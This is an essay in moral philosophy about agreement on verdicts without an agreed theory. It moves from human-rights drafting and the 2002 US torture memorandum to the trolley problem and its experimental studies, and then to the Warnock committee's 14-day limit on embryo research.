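The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the phrase "incompletely theorized agreement" in the 1990s and argued that such agreements are often better than a shared theory. For example, people may agree that a government should protect endangered species, though one cares about the animals, another hopes to find new medicines, and a third thinks God made every species. If they first had to settle whose reason was right, they might never agree to protect the species.

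Sunstein distinguished this from agreement on an abstract rule whose application people dispute. People drafting a constitution may all support equality but disagree about whether it permits separate schools for boys and girls. They have agreed on the theory, or at least on a word from it, and left the result open. Judges more often agree on who should win a case, and on some modest principle that explains why, without agreeing on anything deeper. Sunstein thought this suited judges, who have little time and must keep working together. It also lets a court rule against one side without telling it that its religion or philosophy is false. He admitted that people can agree on an unjust result this way, and may need more theory to discover the injustice.

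Sunstein's defence fits the American commissioners' rules for research on children better than it fits the Declaration. The governments did leave out their deepest reasons, as he recommends. The Dutch delegate regretted that the text did not mention man's divine origin, and Roth, in *P. C. Chang and Charles Malik*, credits the Chinese drafter P. C. Chang with helping to keep it religiously neutral. But the governments also left most of the particular results unsettled. For example, "No one shall be subjected to torture" leaves open whether an interrogator may keep a prisoner awake for a week.

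The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre was harsher in *After Virtue* (1981), where he called human rights fictions and accused the UN of "not giving good reasons for any assertions whatsoever". Critics with similar views add that people who justify a right in opposite ways mean different things by it and so agree only on words. This goes too far, because a Catholic and a communist who both call the rack torture and want to ban it agree on more than words, even if they disagree about God. The criticism is stronger for words like "democracy", which the Polish and American delegates applied to quite different governments.

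The debate on religion shows that sharing a doctrine does not guarantee agreement either. Egypt's delegate had reservations about the right to change one's religion, partly because he feared it would encourage Christian missionaries. Pakistan's delegate, Mohammed Zafrullah Khan, supported the right without limitation. In the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1948), he quotes the Koran as leaving each person to choose whether to believe. Both countries voted for the Declaration, while Saudi Arabia, which also appealed to Islam, abstained.

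### A consensus or a truce

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how a society could remain stable and just when its citizens hold irreconcilable religious and moral doctrines. He hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same political principles and each supports them from his own doctrine. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, or truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where neither side could defeat the other, they sometimes tolerated each other, but either would have stopped once it was strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus would keep tolerating others even if they gained the power to suppress them, because their own doctrines give them a moral reason to.

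Zafrullah Khan's speech fits the idea of an overlapping consensus, since he defended freedom of religion as a Muslim and not as a concession. But a speech or a vote cannot show what a government will do when it can do as it likes. Britain voted for the ban on torture in 1948, yet its colonial officials tortured detainees during the Kenyan uprising of the 1950s, as the British government acknowledged in 2013. The detainees could not retaliate, so by Rawls's test Britain's support for the ban was weaker than it looked.

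Rawls did not expect every society to accept the whole Declaration. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he treated Articles 3 to 18 as human rights proper, subject to some questions of interpretation, and thought that well-ordered societies could honour them without being liberal. He regarded Article 1 as a statement of liberal aspirations. The votes of 1948 fit this division fairly well. The Assembly was unanimous on all of Rawls's sixteen articles except those on freedom of movement and freedom of religion.

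Even an insincere agreement can be useful to the people it is supposed to protect. Czechoslovakia abstained in 1948, but in the 1970s it ratified two human rights treaties based on the Declaration. In January 1977 a group of dissidents published Charter 77, which compared the promises in those treaties with how the government actually behaved. The dissidents did not need to persuade the government of any theory of rights to make this comparison, though it still arrested several of them.

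### Whether several routes are safer than one

Agreement without agreed reasons might also be better evidence than a single theory's conclusion. Suppose a woman is 50 per cent confident in Christian natural law and 30 per cent confident in utilitarianism, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that both are false. If only natural law implies that torture is wrong, she should be at least 50 per cent confident that it is. If both theories imply it, she should be at least 80 per cent confident. She could then stop believing one theory and still have the other as a reason to oppose torture.

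This helps people who are unsure of their theory. Maritain was sure of his, and he thought the communists had reached the right conclusion from false premises, so their agreement gave him little further reason to believe the conclusion. He might have taken their agreement as a sign that they had recognised the truth in some other way and found reasons afterwards. In that case, their recognition of the truth, rather than their theory, would make their agreement good evidence.

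The argument also assumes that the theories reach the verdict independently. Moral philosophers usually adjust their theories to fit clear cases, as Rawls recommended. If a theory permitted torturing children for fun, its defenders would revise it or give it up. Theories that have been selected and revised to fit this verdict will naturally agree on it, so their agreement isn't independent. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides", but their theories converged only after he had revised each of them considerably.

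Maritain's own history suggests that people adjust religious doctrines too. In the 1930s, Lorenzini explains, he defended the rights of the human person as the Church traditionally taught them, and held that only the Church could interpret natural law. From 1939, as a refugee from the war and under the influence of American Catholics who were fighting anti-Semitism, he came to identify those rights with those declared by the American and French revolutionaries. He then argued that natural law had supported them all along. No papal document cited the Declaration until 1963. So Maritain became convinced that people needed the modern list of rights because he saw what the Nazis were doing, and then reinterpreted Catholic doctrine to support that list, rather than reaching it independently through doctrine.

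The history of torture is similar. In 1252 Pope Innocent IV authorised the torture of suspected heretics, and courts in much of Europe tortured suspects for centuries. Most European states abolished the practice between about 1750 and 1830, whatever their official religion. Shared experience and shared arguments more likely explain this than each doctrine producing the ban by itself within the same few generations. The arguments may have been good, and people who had seen the concentration camps had learned something about cruelty. But an observer should not count the Catholic, Protestant and secular condemnations as three separate discoveries.

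Different reasons also support different exceptions. A utilitarian who opposes torture because it does more harm than good should accept it if torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb that will kill thousands. Someone who thinks torture violates a dignity nobody can forfeit will oppose it even then. Both can sign the same article, and they may not notice that they disagree about exceptions until somebody claims to have such a prisoner.

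### What the ban on torture excludes

In August 2002, Jay Bybee and John Yoo, lawyers at the US Justice Department, advised the White House on how harshly the CIA could treat captured members of al-Qaeda. American law made it a crime to torture anyone abroad, and defined torture as an act intended to cause "severe physical or mental pain or suffering". Bybee and Yoo decided that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", a standard they took from laws about emergency medical treatment. Mental suffering, they said, had to cause psychological harm lasting months or years. They added that an interrogator who committed torture might plead necessity if he was trying to prevent an attack.

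On the same day, the department approved a list of methods that included waterboarding, in which interrogators tie a prisoner down, cover his face with a cloth and pour water over it so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month. The world's agreement on the ban did not protect him. Like Euthyphro's relatives, who accepted that wrongdoers must be punished, the officials accepted the rule but denied that it covered what they were doing.

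A newspaper obtained the memorandum in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it within weeks. In December the department issued a replacement that dropped the definition's comparison with organ failure. Lawyers with very different political and religious views had attacked the original, and they had no need to settle first why torture is wrong. If an interrogator pulls out a man's fingernails, the man will recover, and his pain may be nothing like that of organ failure, but anyone who understands the word "torture" calls this torture. A definition that leaves this case in doubt is bad for the same reason as a definition of "bird" that leaves out sparrows.

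Waterboarding had also come before American courts already. In 1983 federal prosecutors convicted a Texas sheriff and his deputies of using water in much the same way to get confessions, and the appeal court called it torture. The memorandum did not discuss the case. Critics had grounds for preferring their own definition of "torture" to Bybee and Yoo's because people already agreed about many examples. They would have had none if governments had been able to agree on the word only because it excluded nothing. The examples gave the rule in Article 5 its content, so the article did not need to list them.

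However, the critics won less than they seemed to. The department said in a footnote to the replacement that its earlier conclusions about particular methods would be the same under the new standard, and it approved waterboarding again in 2005. President Obama forbade officials to rely on these opinions in 2009. In polls after 2004, roughly half of Americans said that torturing suspected terrorists was at least sometimes justified. Many people who supported the ban in general evidently did not regard it as absolute.

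People acting in good faith can also disagree about whether a method is torture. In 1971 British soldiers in Northern Ireland hooded prisoners, made them stand against a wall for hours, played loud noise at them, and deprived them of sleep and food. The European Commission of Human Rights unanimously called this torture. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was inhuman and degrading treatment but not torture. The judges did not have to agree on the right word to find that Britain had acted illegally, because the European Convention on Human Rights forbids both. Article 5 of the Declaration also forbids both, so a method that falls just short of torture may still be forbidden.

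In a 2005 article on the memorandum, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned the demand for an exact boundary. A driver can reasonably ask how fast he may go, because driving is legitimate and the limit has to lie somewhere. It is much less reasonable for an interrogator to ask exactly how much pain he may inflict on a helpless prisoner. Waldron's argument is persuasive about people who want to know how much cruelty they can get away with, but it is less helpful to a judge who has to decide whether a particular officer committed a crime.

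### What the drafters left open

The governments also unanimously approved Article 3, which gives everyone a right to life, though they had not agreed about the death penalty or about when the right begins. Czechoslovakia's delegate complained that the Assembly had refused to abolish the death penalty even in peacetime, and thirteen days after the vote the Allies hanged seven convicted Japanese leaders in Tokyo. During the drafting, delegates from Chile and Lebanon wanted to protect life from conception. Others objected that several countries permitted abortion in some circumstances, and the Commission left that wording out.

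The drafters considered whether the right to life begins before birth and chose not to answer, so nobody could accuse an official of twisting the text on this question, as critics accused Bybee and Yoo of doing. Governments that wanted an answer had to negotiate one. In 1969 a group of American states adopted a convention that protects life by law "in general, from the moment of conception", and they still disagree about how much "in general" allows. A critic of the torture memorandum could point to acts that both sides already called torture and ask how waterboarding differed. Opponents and supporters of abortion both condemn killing a newborn, but they disagree about whether an embryo is similar enough to a newborn for that comparison to settle whether abortion is wrong.

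## The trolley and the transplant: shared verdicts with no agreed principle

Abortion also led philosophers to the most widely discussed imaginary cases in modern ethics. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) tried to clarify the subject by first asking when anyone may kill an adult to save others. She noticed that people have strong convictions about particular such killings but struggle to state the principles behind them. Philosophers have been looking for those principles for almost sixty years.

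### The cases

Foot's best-known example was the driver of a runaway tram. Later writers usually discuss these three cases:

- In *Switch*, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman.
- In *Footbridge*, there is no side track. The bystander is on a bridge over the line, next to a very fat man. If he pushes the man off, the man's body will stop the trolley, and the man will die.
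- In *Transplant*, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. He refuses to give up his organs, but the surgeon could cut him up and save all five.

In each case, one person dies if somebody acts, and five die if nobody does. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everybody she asked said Foot's driver may turn his trolley, the surgeon may not operate, and nobody may push the fat man. She thought a bystander may turn the trolley too. The *trolley problem* is to explain why these verdicts differ when the numbers are the same. A utilitarian can oppose the operation because it would frighten people away from hospitals, but most people think it would be wrong even if nobody ever found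 out.

### Intended deaths and foreseen deaths

Catholic moralists have long used the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to intend that harm as an end or a means. Foot explained its appeal by comparing the driver with a judge. A mob will kill five hostages unless the judge punishes somebody for a crime, and he could save them by framing an innocent man. If the workman on the side track survives by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver will not then attack him with a crowbar. But the judge's plan requires a death, so if the innocent man survives the hanging, the judge has to kill him some other way.

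Foot rejected the doctrine of double effect because of another case. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect and would help no one, so the doctrine seems to permit making the gas, but Foot thought that doing so would be plainly wrong.

The doctrine also needs a way to decide what a person intends. Foot imagined potholers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have dynamite, and they might claim that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Everyone would find this excuse absurd. But someone who pushes a man off a bridge needs only the man's weight, not his death, and a defender of the doctrine has to explain why the pusher cannot make the same excuse.

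### Killing and letting die

Foot argued that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few people as possible. The surgeon has to choose between killing one person and failing to save five, and the stricter duty forbids the killing. This also explains why the hospital may not make the gas.

Thomson introduced the bystander to show that Foot's principle cannot be the whole answer. The bystander kills one man if he turns the trolley but only lets five die if he leaves the switch alone, so the principle implies that he should do nothing. Yet Thomson was fairly confident that he may turn it.

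The principle also seems to permit too much. Thomson imagined that the surgeon had poisoned the five patients himself to inherit their money, and now regrets it. Unless he operates, he will have killed five people instead of one, but he still may not cut up the young man. One could reply that he poisoned them in the past, and that the principle applies only to what he can do now. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) gives an example that avoids this reply. The driver is steering towards the five and can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a fat man off a bridge into its path. He must now kill either five people or one, and Kamm thinks he may not press the button.

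### Redirecting a threat

Perhaps the surgeon is wrong because he uses the young man as a mere means. Thomson proposed testing this by asking whether the rescue would still work if the victim vanished beforehand. It would in Switch but not in Transplant. She then described *Loop*, in which the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would reach the five from the other direction if the one workman's body did not stop it. The rescue now depends on him, but Thomson could not believe that a bit of extra track made a major moral difference.

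She proposed instead that a person may make something that already threatens five people threaten one person, provided he does not violate any important right of that person in doing so. The surgeon does not redirect a threat, because organ failure never threatens the young man. The man on the footbridge ends up in the trolley's path, but only because somebody shoved him there, which would violate his rights even if he landed unhurt.

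Kamm had earlier devised a case that challenges this principle. The five people are sitting on a giant turntable, and a bystander can turn it to move them out of the trolley's path. The turntable will hit and kill somebody standing beside it. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn it, and many philosophers agree. But the trolley never threatens the victim, who dies because the turntable has become a new threat.

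| Case | Usual verdict | Double effect | Foot's principle | Thomson's principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver turns the trolley | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Switch | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Loop | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Transplant | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
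| Hospital gas | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Driver topples a man | Wrong (Kamm) | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Turntable | Permissible (Kamm) | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |

Thomson's principle does best, but she admitted that she did not see clearly why redirected threats should be an exception. In one of her own variants, the side track has been unused for ten years, and the Mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic there, guaranteeing that no trolley will ever use it. He is now standing at the switch. Thomson thought he plainly may not turn the trolley onto a picnicker, and she was surprised that some of the people she asked thought he may.

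Kamm proposes a principle that fits nearly all the cases. Roughly, a person may cause a death by the very event that puts the five out of danger, such as the trolley's turning away from them, but not by a mere means to their safety, such as a bomb that stops the trolley. Critics find it hard to see why this difference should matter so much to the person who dies. A principle adjusted to fit existing verdicts may also fail on a new case, and it can't easily justify the verdicts it was adjusted to fit.

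### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson instead gave up one of the verdicts. She imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that he may not save the five by sacrificing the workman when he could sacrifice himself. Morality does not require him to give up his life, so he may let the five die. The bystander in Switch cannot turn the trolley onto himself, but Thomson argued that if he would refuse to do so given the choice, he cannot decently sacrifice someone else. She concluded that he may not turn the trolley, which removes her objection to Foot.

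Kamm replies that people may sometimes impose burdens that they would not volunteer to bear. Citizens who would never enlist may vote for conscription, provided they can be drafted too. A bystander may shield the five even if the trolley will bounce off the shield and kill someone else, and even if he would not have used the shield had the trolley been going to bounce towards him. Thomson also argued that the workman has not consented to die. Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, answers that most people already knew this and still thought five deaths worse. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also concludes that her second view is mistaken, but admits that every solution to the problem is controversial.

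The critics probably have the better arguments here, but Thomson's change of mind is still evidence about the case. She had defended the bystander since 1976, and she knew the arguments as well as anyone. Only people who already accepted some form of consequentialism have similarly found a principle they liked and concluded from it that the surgeon may operate.

### What 70,000 people chose

"Everybody" in Thomson's paper means the people she happened to ask. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website they built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Each visitor saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order, with pictures of the two possible outcomes, and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged across the countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one person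 in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. Support for the sacrifice was highest in Switch and lowest in Footbridge in all 42 countries.

These figures do not measure what whole populations think, because the visitors chose to take part and about a third of them were young men with a college education. The question also differed from Thomson's, since a person may think the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley without thinking he should. Even so, Footbridge is clearly a hard case by the definition used here. Philosophers are more reluctant to push, but they disagree too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 63 per cent favoured turning the trolley and 13 per cent opposed it, while 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. People in different countries agree that pushing is harder to justify than turning, but they do not agree that pushing is wrong.

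Awad and colleagues also found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save others in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlation was strong, at 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. Other researchers had found that people distrust those who favour such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues suggest that being distrusted does more harm where people keep the same companions for life. If they are right, some of the variation between countries comes from concern for reputation, which is not evidence about whether it is permissible to push the man off the bridge.

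### What makes pushing seem worse

In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues varied how the man left the bridge. About 31 per cent of their American participants approved of pushing him by hand, 33 per cent of pushing him with a pole, and about 60 per cent of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Greene called the important factor *personal force*, which the agent uses when his own muscles move the victim. In another version, the agent had to run along a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocked a man off on the way, and 81 per cent approved. So personal force made a large difference only when the agent used the victim to stop the trolley.

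In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Hartanto and Tiong (2022) report an attempt to repeat these experiments in 45 countries. Personal force made people less approving of the sacrifice in every group of cultures. The evidence that personal force matters more when the victim is used as a means was good in Western countries but inconclusive in Eastern and Southern ones, where the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. They found no strong link between these effects and how individualist a country is.

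People often cannot say which feature of a case they are responding to. In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman describe a study of about 300 people, mostly from English-speaking Western countries, who judged pairs of cases that differed in a single respect. They judged harm worse if the agent acted instead of failing to act, touched the victim, or intended the harm as a means. When asked for reasons, 80 per cent could identify the difference between acting and failing to act, 60 per cent the difference that contact made, and only 30 per cent the difference between a means and a side effect. This is better evidence than Toulmin's memories of the Commission that people can share verdicts without knowing the principle behind them, though it also suggests that the participants were following one.

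### Philosophers and the order of questions

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether experts judge such cases more consistently than other people do. They gave pairs of dilemmas to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, several hundred other academics, and more than a thousand people outside universities, and varied which case came first. People who read about pushing before they read about the switch were more likely to treat the two alike, mainly because they judged turning the trolley more harshly. The order influenced the philosophers about as much as it influenced everyone else. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, so some of them apparently chose a principle to fit a verdict that depended on the order of the questions.

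In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some philosophers to pause and consider other versions of the case before answering. Neither this nor expertise on the issues reduced the order effect. Nobody thinks that reading about one act can make another wrong, so these results are a more serious problem for intuitions about trolleys than cultural differences are. Members of a culture might be noticing something that others miss.

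Knobe's explanation of split survey answers in *Conflicting Intuitions* (2026) would also explain this instability. Knobe argues that when half the participants choose one answer and half the other, most of them probably have both intuitions, rather than each half having a different one. One mental process makes pushing the man seem right because it saves more people, another makes it seem wrong in itself, and each person then has to choose. If so, something as small as the previous question could easily change a person's answer.

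Knobe's most direct evidence comes from topics other than moral dilemmas. When researchers let people rate two opposed views of free will separately, most agreed with both. When another researcher asked whether the original ship was the one with every plank replaced or the one rebuilt from the old planks, most people said both answers made sense. For moral dilemmas, Knobe relies more on psychological theories and on earlier findings that people who favour the sacrifice still feel drawn to the opposite answer. He calls the evidence as a whole "moderate". He also limits his claim to questions philosophers have long disputed, and says it may not apply to whether it is wrong to torture innocent children.

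If Knobe is right, the 51 per cent who would push the man and the 49 per cent who would not may share almost all the same feelings. That agreement does not help someone on the bridge decide whether to push him.

### The case for ignoring the footbridge

Greene and Peter Singer think the intuition against pushing someone in Footbridge deserves no weight. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas. Cases like Footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than cases like Switch did. Greene concluded that the idea of pushing someone triggers a quick emotional reaction, and that people approve of pushing only if slower reasoning about the numbers overrides that reaction.

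Singer added an evolutionary explanation in 2005. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, with their hands, sticks or stones, so they evolved a strong aversion to killing that way but not to killing by throwing a switch. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only recently. He concluded that people should disregard their reaction to Footbridge and keep the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. If the same reasoning covers other objections to doing whatever saves the most lives, it supports utilitarianism.

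Hauser and colleagues offer some further evidence that emotion is involved. They describe six patients with damage to a part of the brain that connects emotion with decisions. These patients were more willing than other people to throw a man off a bridge to save five, but they differed from others only in difficult cases. When healthy people nearly all agreed about an emotionally charged act, the patients agreed with them. Six people is a very small sample, but their answers suggest that the clearest verdicts do not depend on this emotional response alone.

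### Berker's and Kamm's replies

The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009 that the neuroscience contributes almost nothing to this argument. Discarding the footbridge verdict requires assuming that personal force is morally irrelevant. That assumption is a moral intuition, which no brain scan can confirm, and Greene and Singer reached it the same way everybody else reaches theirs. Berker also criticised the early experiments. Greene had reported that people took longer to approve of "personal" killings than to condemn them, as if they were overcoming an emotion. But his list included easy cases that nearly everybody condemned at once, such as an architect who pushes his unpleasant boss off a building. The difference disappeared when these were removed, and Greene accepted the correction.

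Greene replied that the science is still useful. People do not know they are responding to personal force until an experiment shows it, and once they know, many will agree that it should not matter. This defence is reasonable and needs no theory about evolution, but it makes his argument much like any other attempt to persuade someone that two cases are relevantly similar.

Kamm denies that personal force explains the verdicts. She thinks it is as wrong to topple the man with a machine as to push him by hand, and that a bystander may push the turntable even though it will crush someone. Greene's results partly contradict her, since far more people approved of the trapdoor than of the push. But about 87 per cent of Greene's participants approved of turning the trolley in Switch, so the trapdoor closed only about half the gap in approval between Switch and the push. The other half may come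 from the fact that the man on the bridge is a means of stopping the trolley, which Catholic moralists considered important long before brain scans existed. Removing the influence of personal force would therefore weaken the case against pushing but not eliminate it.

### Whether the other intuitions are safer

Greene and Singer still need to trust the intuition that it is better to save five people than one. This intuition has an evolutionary history too, since people whose groups saved more of their members presumably left more descendants. Street's argument therefore threatens it as much as other moral intuitions. Singer thinks reason can grasp the equal importance of everyone's good, and points out that natural selection is unlikely to have favoured caring equally about strangers. That may explain why few people live by the principle, but it does not show that those who accept it have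 recognised a truth.

Not everyone accepts it, either. Foot thought it obvious that a doctor with a scarce drug should give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply rather than to one who needs all of it. Elizabeth Anscombe replied in the same issue of the *Oxford Review* that the doctor may give it to the one. She argued that none of the five could complain that he owed it to them, because the drug was not wasted.

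If people kept only the intuition about numbers, they would also have to accept that the surgeon may operate whenever he could keep it secret and nothing else would go wrong. Singer can explain away the horror of this as he explains away the horror of pushing, because the surgeon also kills with his own hands. But most people are much surer that the surgeon would be doing wrong than that evolution has misled them, and Singer's argument gives them little reason to reverse that.

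Intuitions can be sorted by reliability without favouring one moral theory. *A Defense of Intuitions* (2008) argues that the experiments critics use against intuitions in fact suggest that some are reliable. In 2010 the psychologist Jennifer Wright found some support for this idea. People's verdicts on some imaginary cases changed with the order of presentation while others stayed the same, and people were more confident about the stable ones. They could therefore tell to some extent which of their verdicts to rely on. Verdicts on Switch and Footbridge do badly on this test, and the verdict that it is wrong to kill a man for his coat would presumably do well. A stable and confident verdict can still be false, as verdicts about slavery were, but the unreliability of verdicts about trolleys is a poor reason to doubt it.

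### A flood and a ventilator

Surgeons do not need to solve the trolley problem to know that they may not kill a healthy visitor for organs. The failure of every proposed principle has not made people less certain of this, and it would be odd if it did. This supports relying on clear verdicts without a theory. But those verdicts settle little about a new case when nobody knows what they have in common.

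Suppose a flood will drown five people in a town. If officials can open a gate and send the water onto a farm where one man lives, they are in much the same position as the bystander in Switch. If they can stop the water only by pushing a man in his heavy van into the gap it is coming through, they are in the position of the bystander on the footbridge. But suppose they can save the five only by keeping pumps running with electricity taken from a clinic, where one patient depends on a ventilator.

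The doctrine of double effect seems to permit this, because the patient's death does not help stop the water, but Thomson's principle seems to forbid it, because the flood never threatens him. The verdict under Foot's principle depends on whether switching off the current kills him or merely stops helping him. One official may compare him to the workman on the side track, and another to the sixth patient in the hospital that makes the gas. They may agree about both of those cases and still not know whether to switch off the current.

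## Research on human embryos: drawing a line through a vague agreement

Unlike the officials in the flooded town, who have to choose between two acts, lawmakers sometimes have to divide a long series of cases, each almost exactly like the next. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill a newborn baby for research, and few people mind if a clinic discards an unfertilised egg. But people disagree about what anyone may do to an embryo or fetus in the nine months between. The Universal Declaration could leave open when the right to life begins, but a scientist growing an embryo in a dish needs to know when to stop, particularly if she could go to prison for continuing.

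### The Warnock committee

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. They often create more embryos than the patient needs, and researchers wanted to study the rest. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend what the law should allow.

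The public's letters were mostly hostile. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) cites a November 1983 tally from the committee's papers that lists 284 letters against experiments on embryos and only eight in favour of IVF. Organisations were more evenly divided. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) counted 33 submissions for embryo research, 36 against and 28 with no clear position, among the 97 she examined. The Catholic bishops wrote that each new life is the life "not of a potential human being but of a ...". The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis thought an embryo's value might rise gradually from zero at conception to "infinity" at birth. Hammond-Browning found no other submission that put this gradualist view so clearly, though most of the committee eventually took a similar view.

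The committee asked how people ought to treat embryos rather than when life begins, which its members regarded as partly a matter of belief. All sixteen agreed that the law should give embryos some protection, and most thought the benefits of research could outweigh that protection for a short time. In their 1984 report, they recommended that researchers should need a licence and that nobody should transfer an embryo used in research to a woman's womb or keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

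The biologist Anne McLaren explained the science to the other committee members. Most of the cells in a very early embryo will form the placenta and membranes, and only a few will form the fetus. At about 14 or 15 days, a line called the *primitive streak* appears among those few. Two streaks can mean identical twins, and if there is no streak, no fetus will develop. Before then, nobody can tell how many individuals the embryo will become, if any. By 14 days, an embryo in the womb has also finished implanting. *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, from the British charity Progress Educational Trust (PET), corrects the common belief that the committee was trying to stop before the nervous system appears. The mistake is understandable, because one organisation that supported 14 days in its evidence did give the nervous system as a reason.

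The philosopher John Harris objected that the streak is irrelevant. If an embryo matters because it could become a human being, it already has that potential before the streak appears, and the streak only shows how many potential human beings there are. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on potential alone. But people who think killing is wrong because it takes away an individual's future have a reason to ask whether an individual exists yet. Norman Ford, a Catholic priest, argued in 1988 that no individual exists until the streak forms. His opponents reply that most embryos never split, and that an embryo which doesn't split seems to be the same organism on day 16 as on day 12.

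Seven members dissented from parts of the recommendations on research. Three opposed all research that destroys embryos, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but objected to creating embryos for research, which the committee therefore approved by only nine to seven.

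### Moral feeling and a number

Warnock had told the committee's staff that she personally saw no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, according to a memorandum that Franklin quotes. She wanted a limit because the public felt strongly that there should be one, and she did not think this was giving in to irrationality. In the report's foreword, the committee said that moral questions involve "strong sentiments" about an activity as well as a calculation of its consequences.

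In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) reports that the committee also unanimously wanted to ban agencies that supply surrogate mothers for profit, and that the public seemed to agree overwhelmingly. She doubted that anyone could work out the agencies' harms and benefits. She thought the ban rested on a feeling that people should not be able to trade in pregnancies, and that this feeling was strong and widespread enough to justify a criminal law. She also denied that anyone is a moral expert, and warned that the most certain people are usually the loudest, so a government can mistake their views for public opinion.

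Most of the public seemed to want some limit on embryo research but did not share a feeling about which day it should be. Warnock told Franklin in 2008 that a stage of development would have been useless as a legal limit, because another scientist might find a more important stage, or somebody might claim that a particular embryo was a late developer. Days are easier to check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14", though she added that the committee had not chosen the number at random. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, said more bluntly that "there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special".

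These are convincing reasons for having a fixed limit, but they support 13 or 16 days just as well as 14. The committee had also considered stopping when implantation begins, at five or six days, and some medical bodies had proposed 21 days. The biology gave the committee a reason to choose a day near the middle of that range, but only if individuality matters.

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists then campaigned for several years, and in 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after 14 days, not counting time in a freezer, or after the primitive streak appears, if that happens sooner.

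### One more day

Suppose researchers may destroy an embryo the day after fertilisation. A single extra day changes the embryo so little that it hardly seems able to make a permissible experiment wrong. This suggests the following argument:

1. Researchers may destroy a human embryo one day after fertilisation.
2. If they may destroy it on one day, they may destroy it on the next.
3. Therefore they may destroy it on day 266, when it is typically a newborn baby.

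Philosophers call this a *sorites* argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version was about removing grains from a heap one at a time. Applying the second premise 265 times leads from the first premise to the conclusion. The argument also works backwards. If it is wrong to kill the baby on day 266, and one day never makes a difference, it was wrong to destroy the embryo on day 1. Anyone who thinks early research is permissible and killing babies is wrong must reject the second premise, even though they cannot say on which day it fails.

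The Catholic bishops can reject the first premise instead, because they draw the line at conception. Fertilisation takes most of a day, so a critic could repeat the argument using steps of a minute. But this barely weakens the bishops' position, since a line that is vague by a day would still rule out nearly everything the researchers wanted to do.

So vagueness explains only part of the disagreement about embryos. It explains why a gradualist cannot name the day on which destroying an embryo becomes wrong, but the bishops and the British Humanist Association, which opposed any legal time limit, would still have disagreed if every word they used had been precise.

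### Three accounts of a borderline case

A *borderline case* is one where a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. For a gradualist, destroying a 40-day-old embryo may be a borderline case of wrongdoing. Philosophers explain such cases in three main ways.

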